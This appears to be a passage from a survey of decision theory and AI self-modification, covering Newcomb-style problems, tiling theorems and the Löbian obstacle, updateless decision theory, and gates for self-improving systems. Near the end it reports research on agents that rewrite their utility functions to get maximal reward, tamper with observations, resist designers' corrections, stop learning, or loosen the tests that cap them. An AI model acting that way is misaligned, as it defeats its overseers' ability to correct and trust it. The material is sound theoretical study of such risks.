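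Schwarz is right that the word "fair" can't settle the matter, but the predictor and the mind reader still differ, as reversing their rewards shows. If the predictor fills the opaque box only for people it expects to take both, followers of CDT, EDT and FDT will all take both and get rich, and none of them needs a new theory. If the mind reader fines everyone except followers of the theory it used to punish, everyone else has to convert to avoid the fine. An FDT agent can do well in both versions of Newcomb's problem by changing what it does, but whatever theory an agent follows, one of the two mind readers will punish it. A causal theorist can accept all this and still deny that it is rational to act to suit a prediction already made.

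### Doing well and choosing well

Schwarz also has an objection that doesn't depend on fairness. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can keep it quiet by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is very good but not perfect at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that you will never be in this position again. Under FDT, you should refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz finds this advice insane because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

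According to Schwarz, whether FDT agents do better than CDT agents depends on how one measures success. Among people who are blackmailed, those who pay do far better, but people who refuse may do better over their whole lives because they are blackmailed less often. An engineer who wants to build a successful agent should look at whole lives. Schwarz accepts that which agent to build is a sensible question, but doesn't think the answer tells the person being blackmailed what to do.

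The engineer could also change what the agent cares about. In Schwarz's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two twins each serve five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves ten. A selfish CDT agent confesses. An agent that cares about its twin's years in prison as much as its own considers the total, which is two years if both stay silent and ten in every other case. Silence is then never worse than confessing, and it is better if the twin stays silent too. Similarly, a proud and vengeful CDT agent would refuse to pay a blackmailer. Schwarz would build CDT agents that care about others. They would still take both of Newcomb's boxes, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. Agents built with these concerns would have fewer motives to modify themselves, but a selfish CDT agent might still rewrite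 itself to acquire them.

Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT leads to a worse life. You know that having children would make you miserable, but you would rather be miserable than never have existed. You have reason to believe your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you might well not exist, so FDT recommends having them. CDT recommends against it, and CDT agents in this position have much better lives. A commenter objected that the story is inconsistent if every generation must choose alike, and Schwarz replied that the generations' choices need not match perfectly.

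An agent's theory can pass the self-modification test and still leave the agent badly off. An FDT agent in this position would presumably not want to convert to CDT, because it would think its father would have converted too. It would keep endorsing FDT and be miserable, just as the CDT agent whose predictor acted before its birth keeps endorsing CDT and stays poor.

### Spohn's enlarged causal theory

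Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, tries to remove the conflict while keeping causal decision theory. After decades as a convinced two-boxer, Spohn had come to think that complaining about rewards for irrationality is a poor sort of rationality.

Spohn separates a decision, which is a state of mind, from the act that carries it out. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle shows why this matters. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scanner finds, by midnight tonight, that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours, and you keep the money whether or not you drink it. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink. You can foresee this, so it seems you can't form the intention tonight. But suppose you decide tonight to drink it, in a way that rules out reconsidering. That decision causes both the scanner's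 reading and the drinking. Since $10,000 outweighs a few hours of illness, CDT, applied to the decision, recommends deciding to drink.

Spohn argues that in Newcomb's problem, too, the decision can cause both the prediction and the act. CDT then recommends deciding to take one box, without requiring any influence to run backwards in time. Spohn's theory is still not equivalent to EDT. In a smoking version of the chewing-gum problem, Spohn sees no point in abstaining, because the gene, not the decision to smoke, causes the cancer.

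But in the usual story, you first hear about the boxes when you are standing in front of them. Spohn therefore has to suppose that you were committed to one-boxing all along and only now discover it, much as you may have believed for years that there are no wild polar bears in Africa without ever considering the matter. Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of the account, and leaves open what general rule should govern agents who make several decisions over time. The proposal also seems to have the same limit as son-of-CDT, because if a predictor worked from your DNA at birth, no decision of yours could have caused its prediction.

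If Spohn is right, a CDT agent need not rewrite itself to deal with an ordinary predictor, because being firmly decided has the same effect. A defender of standard CDT could object that this makes self-binding part of the theory, since being decided, in Spohn's sense, includes refusing to reconsider. Spohn's rule shares this refusal with resolute choice, the policy of sticking to an earlier plan.

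### A norm or a design constraint

If a decision theory should assess whole ways of choosing, as Greene argues, then self-endorsement is a norm of rationality. A theory fails by its own standard if it rates another way of choosing above its own in problems that reward agents only for what they do. But self-endorsement is not enough to make a theory correct, because a rule that simply ranked itself first would also endorse itself.

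If a decision theory should only say which acts are rational, CDT may be correct even though, by its own standard, some of its followers should abandon it. Whichever view of rationality is right, the test can still help predict what machines will do. A machine that runs CDT, can rewrite itself and expects predictors to examine it will probably stop running CDT, so its designer can't rely on any property that depends on CDT. On Spohn's theory, this prediction would apply less often, because a machine that had already made a firm decision would have less to gain from rewriting itself.

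Which problems matter also depends on how the test is used. Used as a norm, the test has to exclude unfair problems, or every theory would fail it. A designer has to consider whatever problems the machine will actually face. Schwarz points out that if someone is set to punish agents that use FDT, an engineer would be wise not to build one. An FDT agent in such a world would have good reason to stop using FDT if it could rewrite itself in time.

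## Can an agent be shown to have no reason to modify itself?

Yudkowsky and Soares defended FDT's stability by going through cases, but a case they did not consider could turn out differently. A proof would cover every problem of a stated kind. Theorists have looked for such proofs, called tiling theorems, since about 2013. They began with agents that act only on what they can prove, and found that these agents have trouble trusting even exact copies of themselves.

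### Agents that act only on proofs

Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, explains the difficulty with a puzzle. A program may be asked whether it would like some chocolate, or it may be given the source code of a second program and asked whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designer wants the program to take the chocolate and to accept a broad range of successors, as long as every program in every chain of successors takes the chocolate too.

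We call a program good if it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. To avoid the circularity, Payor considers every finite chain of programs in which each accepts the next. A program is good if all the programs take the chocolate in every such chain that starts with it. The natural design, which we call Prover, always takes the chocolate and accepts a successor exactly when there is a proof, in a fixed formal system T, that the successor is good. T is a set of axioms and rules strong enough to do arithmetic and to reason about programs and proofs.

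If everything T proves is true, Prover is good, because it takes the chocolate and accepts only good successors. But Prover can't accept a copy of itself, which ought to be the easiest successor to accept.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □P for "T proves P". One might expect T to endorse its own proofs, by proving □P → P ("if T proves P, then P") for every statement P. According to Löb's theorem, T can do this only for statements that it proves anyway:

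If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The argument uses a sentence L that amounts to "if T proves L, then P", or □L → P in symbols. Logicians have a standard way to construct such sentences.

1. Suppose T proves L. Then T proves □L → P, which is what L amounts to. T also proves □L, because it can check its own proof of L. So T proves P. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □P.
2. By assumption, T proves □P → P. Together with step 1, this means that T proves □L → P.
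3. But □L → P is just L, so T has now proved L. It can check that proof, so it proves □L, and by step 2 it proves P.

To accept its copy, Prover needs a proof in T that Prover is good. Suppose T contains one.

1. Then T proves that whenever Prover accepts a program Y, Y is good.
2. Prover accepts Y exactly when T proves that Y is good. So, for every Y, T proves "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good".
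3. By Löb's theorem, T proves of every Y that it is good.
4. One such Y is a program that refuses chocolate. T can also prove that this program is not good, so T contradicts itself.

A consistent T therefore cannot prove that Prover is good. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) named this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their agents take an action only if they can prove that it serves their goal. Such an agent cannot give general approval to a successor that uses the same rule and the same formal system. The successor may be safe, but the agent would have to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, and Löb's theorem rules that out.

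### Ways round the obstacle

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system. If you add to ordinary arithmetic an axiom that its proofs are correct, an agent using the larger system can approve a successor that relies on ordinary arithmetic. Any successor that agent approves must use a still weaker system. An agent whose system is built by repeating this step five times can approve a chain of five successors, each able to prove less than its predecessor, but the chain ends there.

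Logicians can also construct an endless sequence of systems in which each proves the next one sound, but an agent that relies on such a sequence can put off a task forever. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some time, and it doesn't matter when. It proves that its successor will make sure the button is pressed, so it leaves the job to that successor. Each successor does the same, and nobody ever presses the button. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

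Payor gets around the obstacle by changing what the agent has to prove. Under a revised definition, a program is good if it takes the chocolate and, for every successor it accepts, *T proves* that the successor is good in this same sense. A revised Prover accepts a successor exactly when T proves that the successor meets the revised definition. To accept its own copy, it has to show that T has such a proof for every successor the copy accepts. This follows directly from the copy's rule for accepting successors, so the proof is trivial. The revised Prover establishes that a safety proof will exist for any successor it accepts, and doesn't try to establish in advance that all such proofs are correct. It also accepts the original Prover and every successor the original Prover would have accepted.

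However, the revised definition guarantees chocolate all along the chain only if T's proofs are correct, which the agent still can't show. The revised Prover also rejects a program that accepts successors based on a proof *that a proof exists*, although such a program looks harmless. Payor describes the change as specific to this problem, because it works only where another search for proofs follows directly. He traces the idea to a forum comment from thirteen years earlier. One reader worried that the self-referring definition might have many solutions, so that agents built around different ones would distrust each other. The reader then withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem implies that all the solutions are provably equivalent.

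### Trusting choices you can't predict

An agent could avoid some of these difficulties by working out everything its successor would ever do and checking each action. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff excluded this solution with the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, which requires a theorem about trust to allow for an agent that can't predict its successor's exact choices. If you could predict every move of a strong chess engine, you could play as well as the engine and would have little use for it. You can still know that it aims to win and is good at finding winning moves. Trust in a successor has to rest on general facts like these about how it chooses.

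Prover satisfies the principle because it reasons about the rule a program uses to accept successors, without needing a list of them. Demski and colleagues hope that such theorems will eventually apply between people and machines too. Someone who relies on a more capable AI can't foresee its decisions either, and an AI that trusted its human overseers would have no reason to interfere when they modified it.

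### From proofs to probabilities

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An expected-utility maximiser need only expect its successor to do at least as well as the alternatives, without being certain that all the successor's conclusions are true. This removed an obstacle to a tiling theorem but, as Demski and colleagues note, Armstrong did not prove one.

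Sam Eisenstat proved a limited result of this kind for agents whose probabilities come from a logical inductor, an algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The probabilities behave like market prices, and no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from the inductor's mistakes while risking only a limited amount.

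Eisenstat's agent chooses 0 or 1 on every turn, forever, picking whichever it currently estimates to be better. Its utility is a known, computable function of the whole sequence of choices, and later choices matter less and less. At any turn, the agent can consider handing its next few choices to another rule that is quick to compute. For a handover of any fixed length, such as ten turns, the agent's expected gain falls to zero or below in the long run. The theorem rescales the utilities as time passes, since otherwise this result would hold only because little was left to gain.

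The theorem assumes that the agent learns to value "whatever I choose" the same as the option it will choose, even after another rule has been in control for a few turns. This assumption fails if the environment simulates the agent and penalises exactly the option the agent chooses.

Even with the assumption, the result leaves out much of what a designer would want to know. The agent must be able to work out the other rule's choices in advance, so the rule can't depend on what the agent will come to believe later. That excludes any successor as sophisticated as the agent, which is the case the Vingean principle is about. The proof also establishes trust one turn at a time, and it fails if the handover keeps getting longer, because small doubts about each turn can then accumulate. Finally, since utility depends only on the choices plugged into a known function, the agent treats its past choices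 as if it could have varied them while everything else stayed fixed, and so it learns to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The theorem therefore does not cover the problems that gave CDT agents their motive to self-modify.

### Two versions of updateless decision theory

The 2025 theorems of Demski and colleagues are about UDT, for which they knew of no earlier published tiling theorem.

Dai proposed two versions of UDT. To write them down, let D stand for the agent's own policy, so that D(o) is what it does on observing o. Let *u* be its utility and E[ *u* | … ] the utility its prior leads it to expect, given whatever follows the bar. "Argmax" means the option that makes the expression after it largest. UDT 1.0, the version of 2009, picks one action at a time:

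D(o) = argmax over actions *a* of E[ *u* | D(o) = *a* ]

The condition after the bar is "I respond to o with *a*". It leaves open whether o happens, which makes the theory updateless. In counterfactual mugging, where o is Omega's request for money, the formula still assigns $45 to paying and $0 to refusing after the coin has landed heads.

Dai found in 2010 that UDT 1.0 can fail to coordinate with itself. Demski and colleagues illustrate the problem with a game. You offer the agent a red button and a green one. After it has pressed one, you erase its memory of that, tell it that this is its second try, and have it press again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

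UDT 1.0 chooses separately on each try because "first try" and "second try" are different observations. Suppose that on each try the agent gives probability *g* to pressing green on the other one, whatever it does now. Then green is worth 10*g* dollars and red is worth 5(1 − *g*), so red is better whenever *g* is below one third. With *g* at 0.2, green is worth $2 and red $4. The agent presses red twice and gets $5, and each press is the best response to the other. If you had not told it which try it was on, it would have had one observation and made one choice for both tries, which would have been green.

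UDT 1.1 avoids the trap by choosing the whole policy together:

D = argmax over policies π of E[ *u* | D = π ]

The button game has four policies. Green–green is worth $10, red–red is worth $5 and the two mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent presses green on both tries, whatever it would have guessed about itself.

### The theorem for whole policies

A tiling theorem has to compare policies that include self-modification with policies that don't. In this framework, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in certain ways to certain other observations. Each such action is paired with one that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For example, a robot rewiring itself with a soldering iron is paired with the robot making the same movements without changing any wires.

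A policy's effective policy is the result of replacing each self-modifying action with its double and writing the responses that action would have forced directly into the policy, until no self-modification remains. For example, one policy for the button game presses green on the first try while rewiring the agent to press green on the second. If nothing has changed by the second try, the policy presses red. Its effective policy is to press green on both tries, with a pretence of rewiring during the first. Demski and colleagues assume that this procedure always ends in a single answer, which excludes problems where two self-modifications undo each other endlessly.

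The main assumption, Policy Fairness, is that any two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. So the agent's expected utility depends on how it will behave, regardless of whether that behaviour comes from ordinary choice or self-modification.

The first theorem is that, under Policy Fairness, UDT 1.1 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying policy. To prove it, take any self-modifying policy M. Its effective policy, eff(M), contains no self-modification, so removing self-modifications from eff(M) changes nothing, and eff(eff(M)) = eff(M). M and eff(M) therefore have the same effective policy and, by Policy Fairness, the same expected utility. So for every self-modifying policy, there is an equally good policy that involves no self-modification.

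The authors find this unsatisfying, because a single calculation settles every response and no part of the agent has to trust another. UDT 1.1 is also hard to run. An agent that might make 20 different observations, with two possible actions for each, has over a million policies to compare. A realistic agent has to leave some of its thinking until it knows what situation it is in, so it can't know beforehand exactly what it will do. UDT 1.0 is a better description of such an agent.

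### The theorems for single actions

The button game shows why UDT 1.0 needs a further assumption. An agent that expects to press red on its second try would rewire itself during the first, because pressing green and forcing a second green earns it $10, while it can earn at most $4 without rewiring.

The second theorem excludes such traps with an assumption called Policy Coordination. Under this assumption, if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent must also judge each action in that policy, individually, to be at least as good as its own action. The red-pressing agent violates this because it rates each green press below red, even though green–green is better overall than what it does.

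Suppose that UDT 1.0 strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one in some situation. Its policy then includes that action. Policy Fairness implies that the effective version of this policy is equally good overall. Policy Coordination then implies that the agent must judge the effective version's action in this situation to be at least as good as the self-modifying one. But the effective version contains only ordinary actions, which contradicts the supposition.

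This is little better as an account of self-trust. The conclusion that the agent has no complaint about its own choices comes almost straight from assuming that it never finds itself in a coordination trap. Demski and colleagues themselves call the assumption bold and unjustifiable, and their third theorem replaces it with assumptions about how the agent reasons about itself. There are five:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each self-modifying action forces the response to exactly one other observation, and the forced response is not itself a self-modification.
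- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** Taking a self-modifying action is worth the same as taking its harmless double, given that the agent would make the forced response anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** Consider the best pair of responses to two observations. The agent may not have worked out what the second response in that pair is. It must still expect to do at least as well, given that it will make "whatever response belongs to the best pair", as it would if someone named the responses.
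- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that its best response to the second observation, considered alone, is the response that belongs to the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know which actions this will lead to.

Let o be the observation the agent is responding to, and let *m* be a self-modifying action available at o that forces the response *b* to observation n. Let *m′* be the harmless double of *m*. The variable *a* ranges over ordinary actions at o, and *c* ranges over responses to n.

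1. By Fine-Grained Fairness, E[ *u* | D(o) = *m* ] equals E[ *u* | D(o) = *m′* and D(n) = *b* ].
2. This is at most the highest value of E[ *u* | D(o) = *a* and D(n) = *b* ], because *m′* is one of the ordinary actions.
3. That is at most the highest value of E[ *u* | D(o) = *a* and D(n) = *c* ], because *b* is one of the possible responses to n.
4. By Faith in Joint Argmax, that is at most the highest value of E[ *u* | D(o) = *a* and D(n) = the response to n in the best pair ].
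5. By Action Coordination, this equals the highest value of E[ *u* | D(o) = *a* and D(n) = the best response to n considered alone ].
6. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already takes for granted that it will make the best response to n considered alone. The second condition adds nothing, and the value equals the highest value of E[ *u* | D(o) = *a* ].

So some ordinary action is at least as good as *m*, and UDT 1.0 does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

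In the button game, *m* is pressing green on the first try while forcing green on the second. It is worth $10, and so is the best pair in step 3. Step 4 replaces the word "green" with a description of the second press. An agent with Faith in Joint Argmax still expects $10 under that description. If it is also certain that the press it will judge best on the second try fits the description, then pressing green now without rewiring is also worth $10, so it has nothing to gain from rewiring. The agent that thinks it has only a 20% chance of pressing green on the second try lacks this certainty, so step 5 fails for it, and it would pay up to $6 for the soldering iron.

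An earlier version of the theorem, which Demski and colleagues keep in an appendix, requires that learning one response never changes which response to another observation is best. This condition excludes the button game, because learning that the other press is red makes red the better choice.

The third theorem comes closer than the others to satisfying the Vingean principle. The agent reasons about its later choice using the rule that will produce it, and the proof never assumes that the agent knows what that choice will be.

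### What fairness leaves out

Tiling theorems need some fairness assumption, as FDT's claim to stability did, but the theorem for UDT 1.1 follows almost entirely from its fairness assumption, Policy Fairness. Policy Fairness amounts to assuming that modifying yourself to behave in a certain way is worth no more than behaving that way. UDT 1.1 can choose any behaviour directly, so under this assumption it gains nothing by modifying itself.

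Fairness also excludes some ordinary reasons for self-modification. Suppose a trading partner can open the robot's case and will deal only with robots whose wiring prevents them from cheating. The robot would then have to actually rewire itself to win the deal, because acting as if it had would not be enough. Or suppose the new wiring lets the robot think faster on the same battery. A policy lists only responses to observations, so it can't represent this advantage. A UDT agent could have good reason to rewire itself in either case, and the theorems would not apply.

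Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, suggests building part of fairness into the definition of a decision problem. Under this definition, the outcome can depend on how the agent's decision procedure answers when given any situation, any number of times, but not directly on the procedure's source code. Omega's game fits the definition because Omega only needs to know whether you would pay. The example of the partner who inspects the robot's wiring does not fit.

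Demski also asks that problems be calibrated, meaning that the beliefs given to an agent match what would happen to an agent with its decision procedure. The smoking version of the chewing-gum problem fails this test for CDT. An agent that knows it follows CDT, and therefore smokes in any case, can't sensibly believe the statistics linking other people's smoking to the gene apply to itself. Demski thinks it deeply unfair to misdescribe a problem to an agent and then mark down its answer. This restriction goes beyond Policy Fairness, which requires only that the agent expect equal results from equal behaviour, not that its expectations be accurate.

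### Which modifications the theorems allow

In the first two theorems, a self-modifying action can force any number of responses at once, so one could represent "become a CDT agent" as an action that forces CDT's answer to every observation. In the third theorem, each modification changes only one response. It therefore shows that an agent wouldn't want to change one of its later choices, but it doesn't cover replacing the agent's entire decision theory.

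Even the more generous framework covers only modifications that force fixed responses, so an agent can't choose a rewrite that depends on its current policy. Demski and colleagues expect later theorems to relax the limits on self-modification considerably, but think some will remain for agents that learn from experience. A permanent change affects infinitely many future responses, and the agent can't have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

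In these theorems, every modification is also certain to work. A follow-up paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust*, drops that assumption and does not treat self-modification as a special class of action. Instead, any action may have some chance, by the agent's own estimate, of disrupting its later computation. Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust: Project Update*, describes this as an incremental improvement. This setup is closer to ordinary life, where taking a new job or having a drink may unintentionally change how a person makes later decisions.

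### How good will an unknown choice be?

Faith in Joint Argmax is a more demanding assumption than it looks. It requires the agent to value its unknown choice at least as highly as it would if it could see the choice. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Most players know they will choose the best move they can find, but not whether it will win a queen or merely save a pawn. Demski and colleagues concede that the assumption comes close to violating the Vingean principle, since an agent that must know the exact value of its future action may need to do much of the work of finding it. The proof also relies on nested expectations, and the agent's probabilities would have to describe themselves without contradiction.

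A later paper, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, examines what happens if the agent gets these values slightly wrong. The chain above uses Faith in Joint Argmax only at step 4, so an error there carries through to the conclusion unchanged. If the agent undervalues its unknown response by at most ε, no self-modifying action can look better than the best ordinary one by more than ε. An agent that undervalues its second button press by 50 cents might pay up to 50 cents to force it.

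The paper then argues that, under further conditions, an agent which makes such decisions repeatedly can learn to correct the error, so that its average preference for self-modification tends to zero. One route assumes that what the agent does in one situation tells it nothing about what it does in the other, and that the best action in the other situation is the same whatever the agent does elsewhere. Another route drops these assumptions but requires the agent to keep trying every combination of actions forever, though less and less often. It can do this safely because fairness lets it test a rewrite without making one, by taking the harmless double and then acting as the rewritten agent would have acted. Both routes are still limited to one changed response per modification.

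### Can an automatic check recognise every improvement?

In many current AI systems, one component proposes a change to the system's code or instructions and an automated gate decides whether to accept it. The gate may be a set of tests or a second model that reviews the change. Ideally it would be sound, accepting only real improvements, and complete, accepting every real improvement. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no gate that always reaches a decision can be both if there is no limit on how long the programs it judges may run.

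Suppose a program scores 1 if it eventually outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. The current program outputs 0. A proposed replacement takes the gate that accepts or rejects replacements and runs it on the replacement's own code. The replacement then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it. The gate therefore either accepts a program no better than the current one or rejects an improvement. A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

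A gate also fails at the easier task of finding just *one* improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one. It fails even if it can read the code that generates the list, because that code can include a proposal whose behaviour depends on what the gate picks. Tossing coins doesn't help either. If a random gate made the right decision at least two thirds of the time on every proposal, a deterministic program could try all its possible coin tosses, take the majority decision and always be right. Moser and colleagues provide a computer-checked version of the main theorems. The theorems don't apply to a gate that consults a person.

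These results are consistent with the tiling theorems. A tiling theorem concerns whether an agent, judging by its own estimates, wants to replace itself, and an agent can satisfy it while overlooking any number of real improvements. For example, a gate that rejects every modification is sound, and an agent behind it would never change. The results do conflict with the idea that the agent's estimates could always be right, because no procedure that always finishes can judge correctly, for every pair of programs, whether one is better than the other. An agent that has to judge its future self in such a setting may therefore undervalue it, and then Faith in Joint Argmax fails.

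The designer can keep soundness by giving up completeness. A gate might accept only changes that come with a proof of improvement, as in the Gödel machine that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. Moser and colleagues show that any such gate misses infinitely many real improvements. Prover, which can't accept its own copy, is overcautious for a related reason.

Both guarantees hold again if the gate scores programs only on what they do within a time limit and evaluates only a limited number of proposals. It can then run every candidate and compare the scores. The self-referring trick no longer works, because a candidate that tries to run the gate inside itself exceeds the time limit and scores nothing.

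But the guarantees now apply only to the score within the time limit. Suppose a program can do ten tasks correctly but finishes each just after the limit. Its measured score is 0 and its true score is 10. An update makes it fast enough at one task but unable to do another. The measured score rises to 1, so the gate accepts the update, while the true score falls to 9. After five such updates, the program does five tasks quickly and fails the other five, so both scores are 5. The program has lost half its true score even though the gate worked as designed and nobody tried to exploit it. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation now and then with a longer time limit, which would expose the loss. They leave open how fast such losses could grow if whatever proposes the updates adapted to the timing of the longer tests.

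## Does stability survive limited reasoning and poor starting beliefs?

The tiling theorems for UDT concern agents that might change how they choose. A program that can edit its own code could also edit its goals, and some goals are much easier to satisfy than others. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a highly capable program that plays chess through a text interface and gets a reward for winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the program can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives everything the maximum score.

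Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would not change its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if its later versions pursue the same one. Everitt and colleagues found that this depends on how the system evaluates its future. At each step in their model, an agent chooses an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will use from the next step on. They compared three kinds of agent.

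A hedonistic agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An ignorant agent scores the future by its present utility function, but predicts its later actions as if its present policy will still choose them. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but takes into account that its modified policy will choose its later actions.

Suppose the chess program has ten games left and would win six of them. If it typed the command, it would stop caring about chess and lose all ten.

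| Kind of agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0 |

Only the realistic agent is safe. The hedonistic agent types the command and then has no reason to play well. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to enjoy its score. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it may ruin itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

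Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function. If a replacement would act worse after some possible observation, its expected utility by the original function is lower, and the agent rejects it. The agent may still accept a replacement that does equally well, such as faster code with the same behaviour. This result is stronger than the theorems for UDT, which show only that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to change. But it covers only situations that the agent reaches, so a replacement might behave terribly in situations that its own actions never lead to.

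The proof also assumes fairness, meaning that the agent's observations can depend on its past actions and observations but not on how it has modified itself. A predictor that reads the agent's policy violates this assumption, so the theorem doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, where CDT agents have a motive to rewrite themselves.

"Safe" here also means safe according to the original utility function. If the designers got that function wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned about their values, the agent may modify itself to stop learning. The chess program could also tamper with the chessboard so that it reports wins, because that changes what the program observes but not its goal.

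Exploration raises a similar difficulty. An agent that never tries options that look inferior can get stuck with false beliefs about the world. But trying them usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore. Exploration also causes trouble for tiling proofs. For example, the argument in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* relies on the agent always taking the option it rates best, so it fails if the agent sometimes explores.

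### Small errors and large losses

Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent optimises perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) examines agents that optimise imperfectly, and agents that optimise perfectly but have some other slight flaw.

Their agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. With γ = 0.9, any future is worth at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The table shows the most the agent can lose, measured by the correct standard from its current step.

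| What is imperfect | Size of the error | Limit on the loss | Example with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | The agent's first choice falls short of the best by up to ε | ε/γ<sup>t−1</sup> at step t, or 1/(1 − γ) if that is smaller | 0.01 at step 1, 10 at step 67 |
| Goals | The utility of each step is wrong by up to ε | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 |
| Beliefs | Probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 |
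| Patience | The agent uses γ when the correct factor is a larger number, γ* | About (2γ*<sup>k</sup> − 1)/(1 − γ*), where k is the number of steps in which γ halves the weight of a reward | 87 out of a possible 100, if γ* = 0.99 |

Only the first limit grows with time. In the example it rises about tenfold every 22 steps, until the agent may be losing everything.

The losses compound because the agent discounts them. A loss of δ at step t looks like only γ<sup>t−1</sup> × δ at step 1, so an agent that overlooks anything smaller than 0.01 may overlook a catastrophe that is far enough away. Tětek and colleagues construct a chain of policies, each installing the next, that earn 1 at every step through step 66 and nothing afterward. With γ = 0.9, the loss measured from step 1 is 0.9<sup>66</sup> × 10, slightly less than 0.01, so such an agent may accept it. Measured from step 67, the same loss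 is 10.

An agent that kept the same margin of error at every step would avoid this problem. At step 2, the loss from the coming collapse is already slightly more than 0.01, so the agent would change course. The self-modifying agent can't, because by step 2 it has replaced itself with a successor whose errors may be larger.

A perfect optimiser with faulty knowledge avoids this decline. It rejects any successor that would do worse by its own slightly wrong goals or beliefs, so the original error persists but doesn't grow. That error can still cause a large loss. The impatient agent in the table may lose 87% of what it could have had, even from the first step.

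These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that a typical agent would do so badly. If the designers themselves discount the future at rate γ, the total loss by their standard never exceeds ε. The result matters when they care about the long run and introduced discounting only to make the agent's calculations manageable. It might help if the agent knew how unreliable it was, but its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors. Whether an agent aware of its unreliability would be more reluctant to modify itself is an open question.

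### Learners that outgrow their data

Self-modification can also undermine an agent's ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers learners that use examples to choose a predictor from some family. In the standard theory, a family is learnable if some number of examples is enough to find, with high probability, a predictor close to the best in the family, whatever process generates the examples. This requires the family to have limited capacity, usually measured by the VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family's predictors can label in every possible way.

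One of their learners sorts numbers into two classes by the sign of a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree whenever that seems useful. Each increase looks like an improvement because the learner fits its examples at least as well as before. But if it has 20 examples and keeps raising the degree until it reaches 19, the polynomial can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next number correctly.

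Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps the general guarantee if and only if all the families of predictors it might reach, taken together, have finite capacity. Limiting each family separately isn't enough, because a family with a single predictor has a VC dimension of zero, yet a learner that can move among all such families can fit anything. A learner without this combined limit may still do well on the data it meets, but nobody can guarantee this in advance. The theorem assumes that the examples are independent and come from a source that doesn't change.

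Their remedy is to apply two tests to every proposed change. The new predictor must beat the old one on separate validation data by a set margin, and the new family must lie within a larger family whose capacity the designer capped before looking at those data. The margin is an allowance for sampling error plus an extra amount τ. With high probability, each accepted change then reduces the true error rate by at least τ. For example, if τ is two percentage points, a learner that starts with an error rate of 30% and can at best reach 10% can accept at most ten changes.

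The guarantee holds only while the tests stay in place. A learner optimized for a higher immediate score may have an incentive to loosen the cap, since the cap blocks some changes that would raise that score. Wang and colleagues suggest making the tests unchangeable, having something outside the learner enforce them, or requiring every change to the tests to preserve the same cap. They don't claim to have solved the problem of protecting whatever enforces the tests. The two-test rule therefore needs protection from the learner, whereas a realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model protects its goal without outside help.

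### Beliefs from before the thinking starts

UDT judges every choice, however late, by its prior, whereas most learners can correct bad early beliefs. Relying on the prior works well in textbook problems, where the prior is the probabilities in the description. But a real reasoner would have to start with whatever beliefs it had before doing much reasoning.

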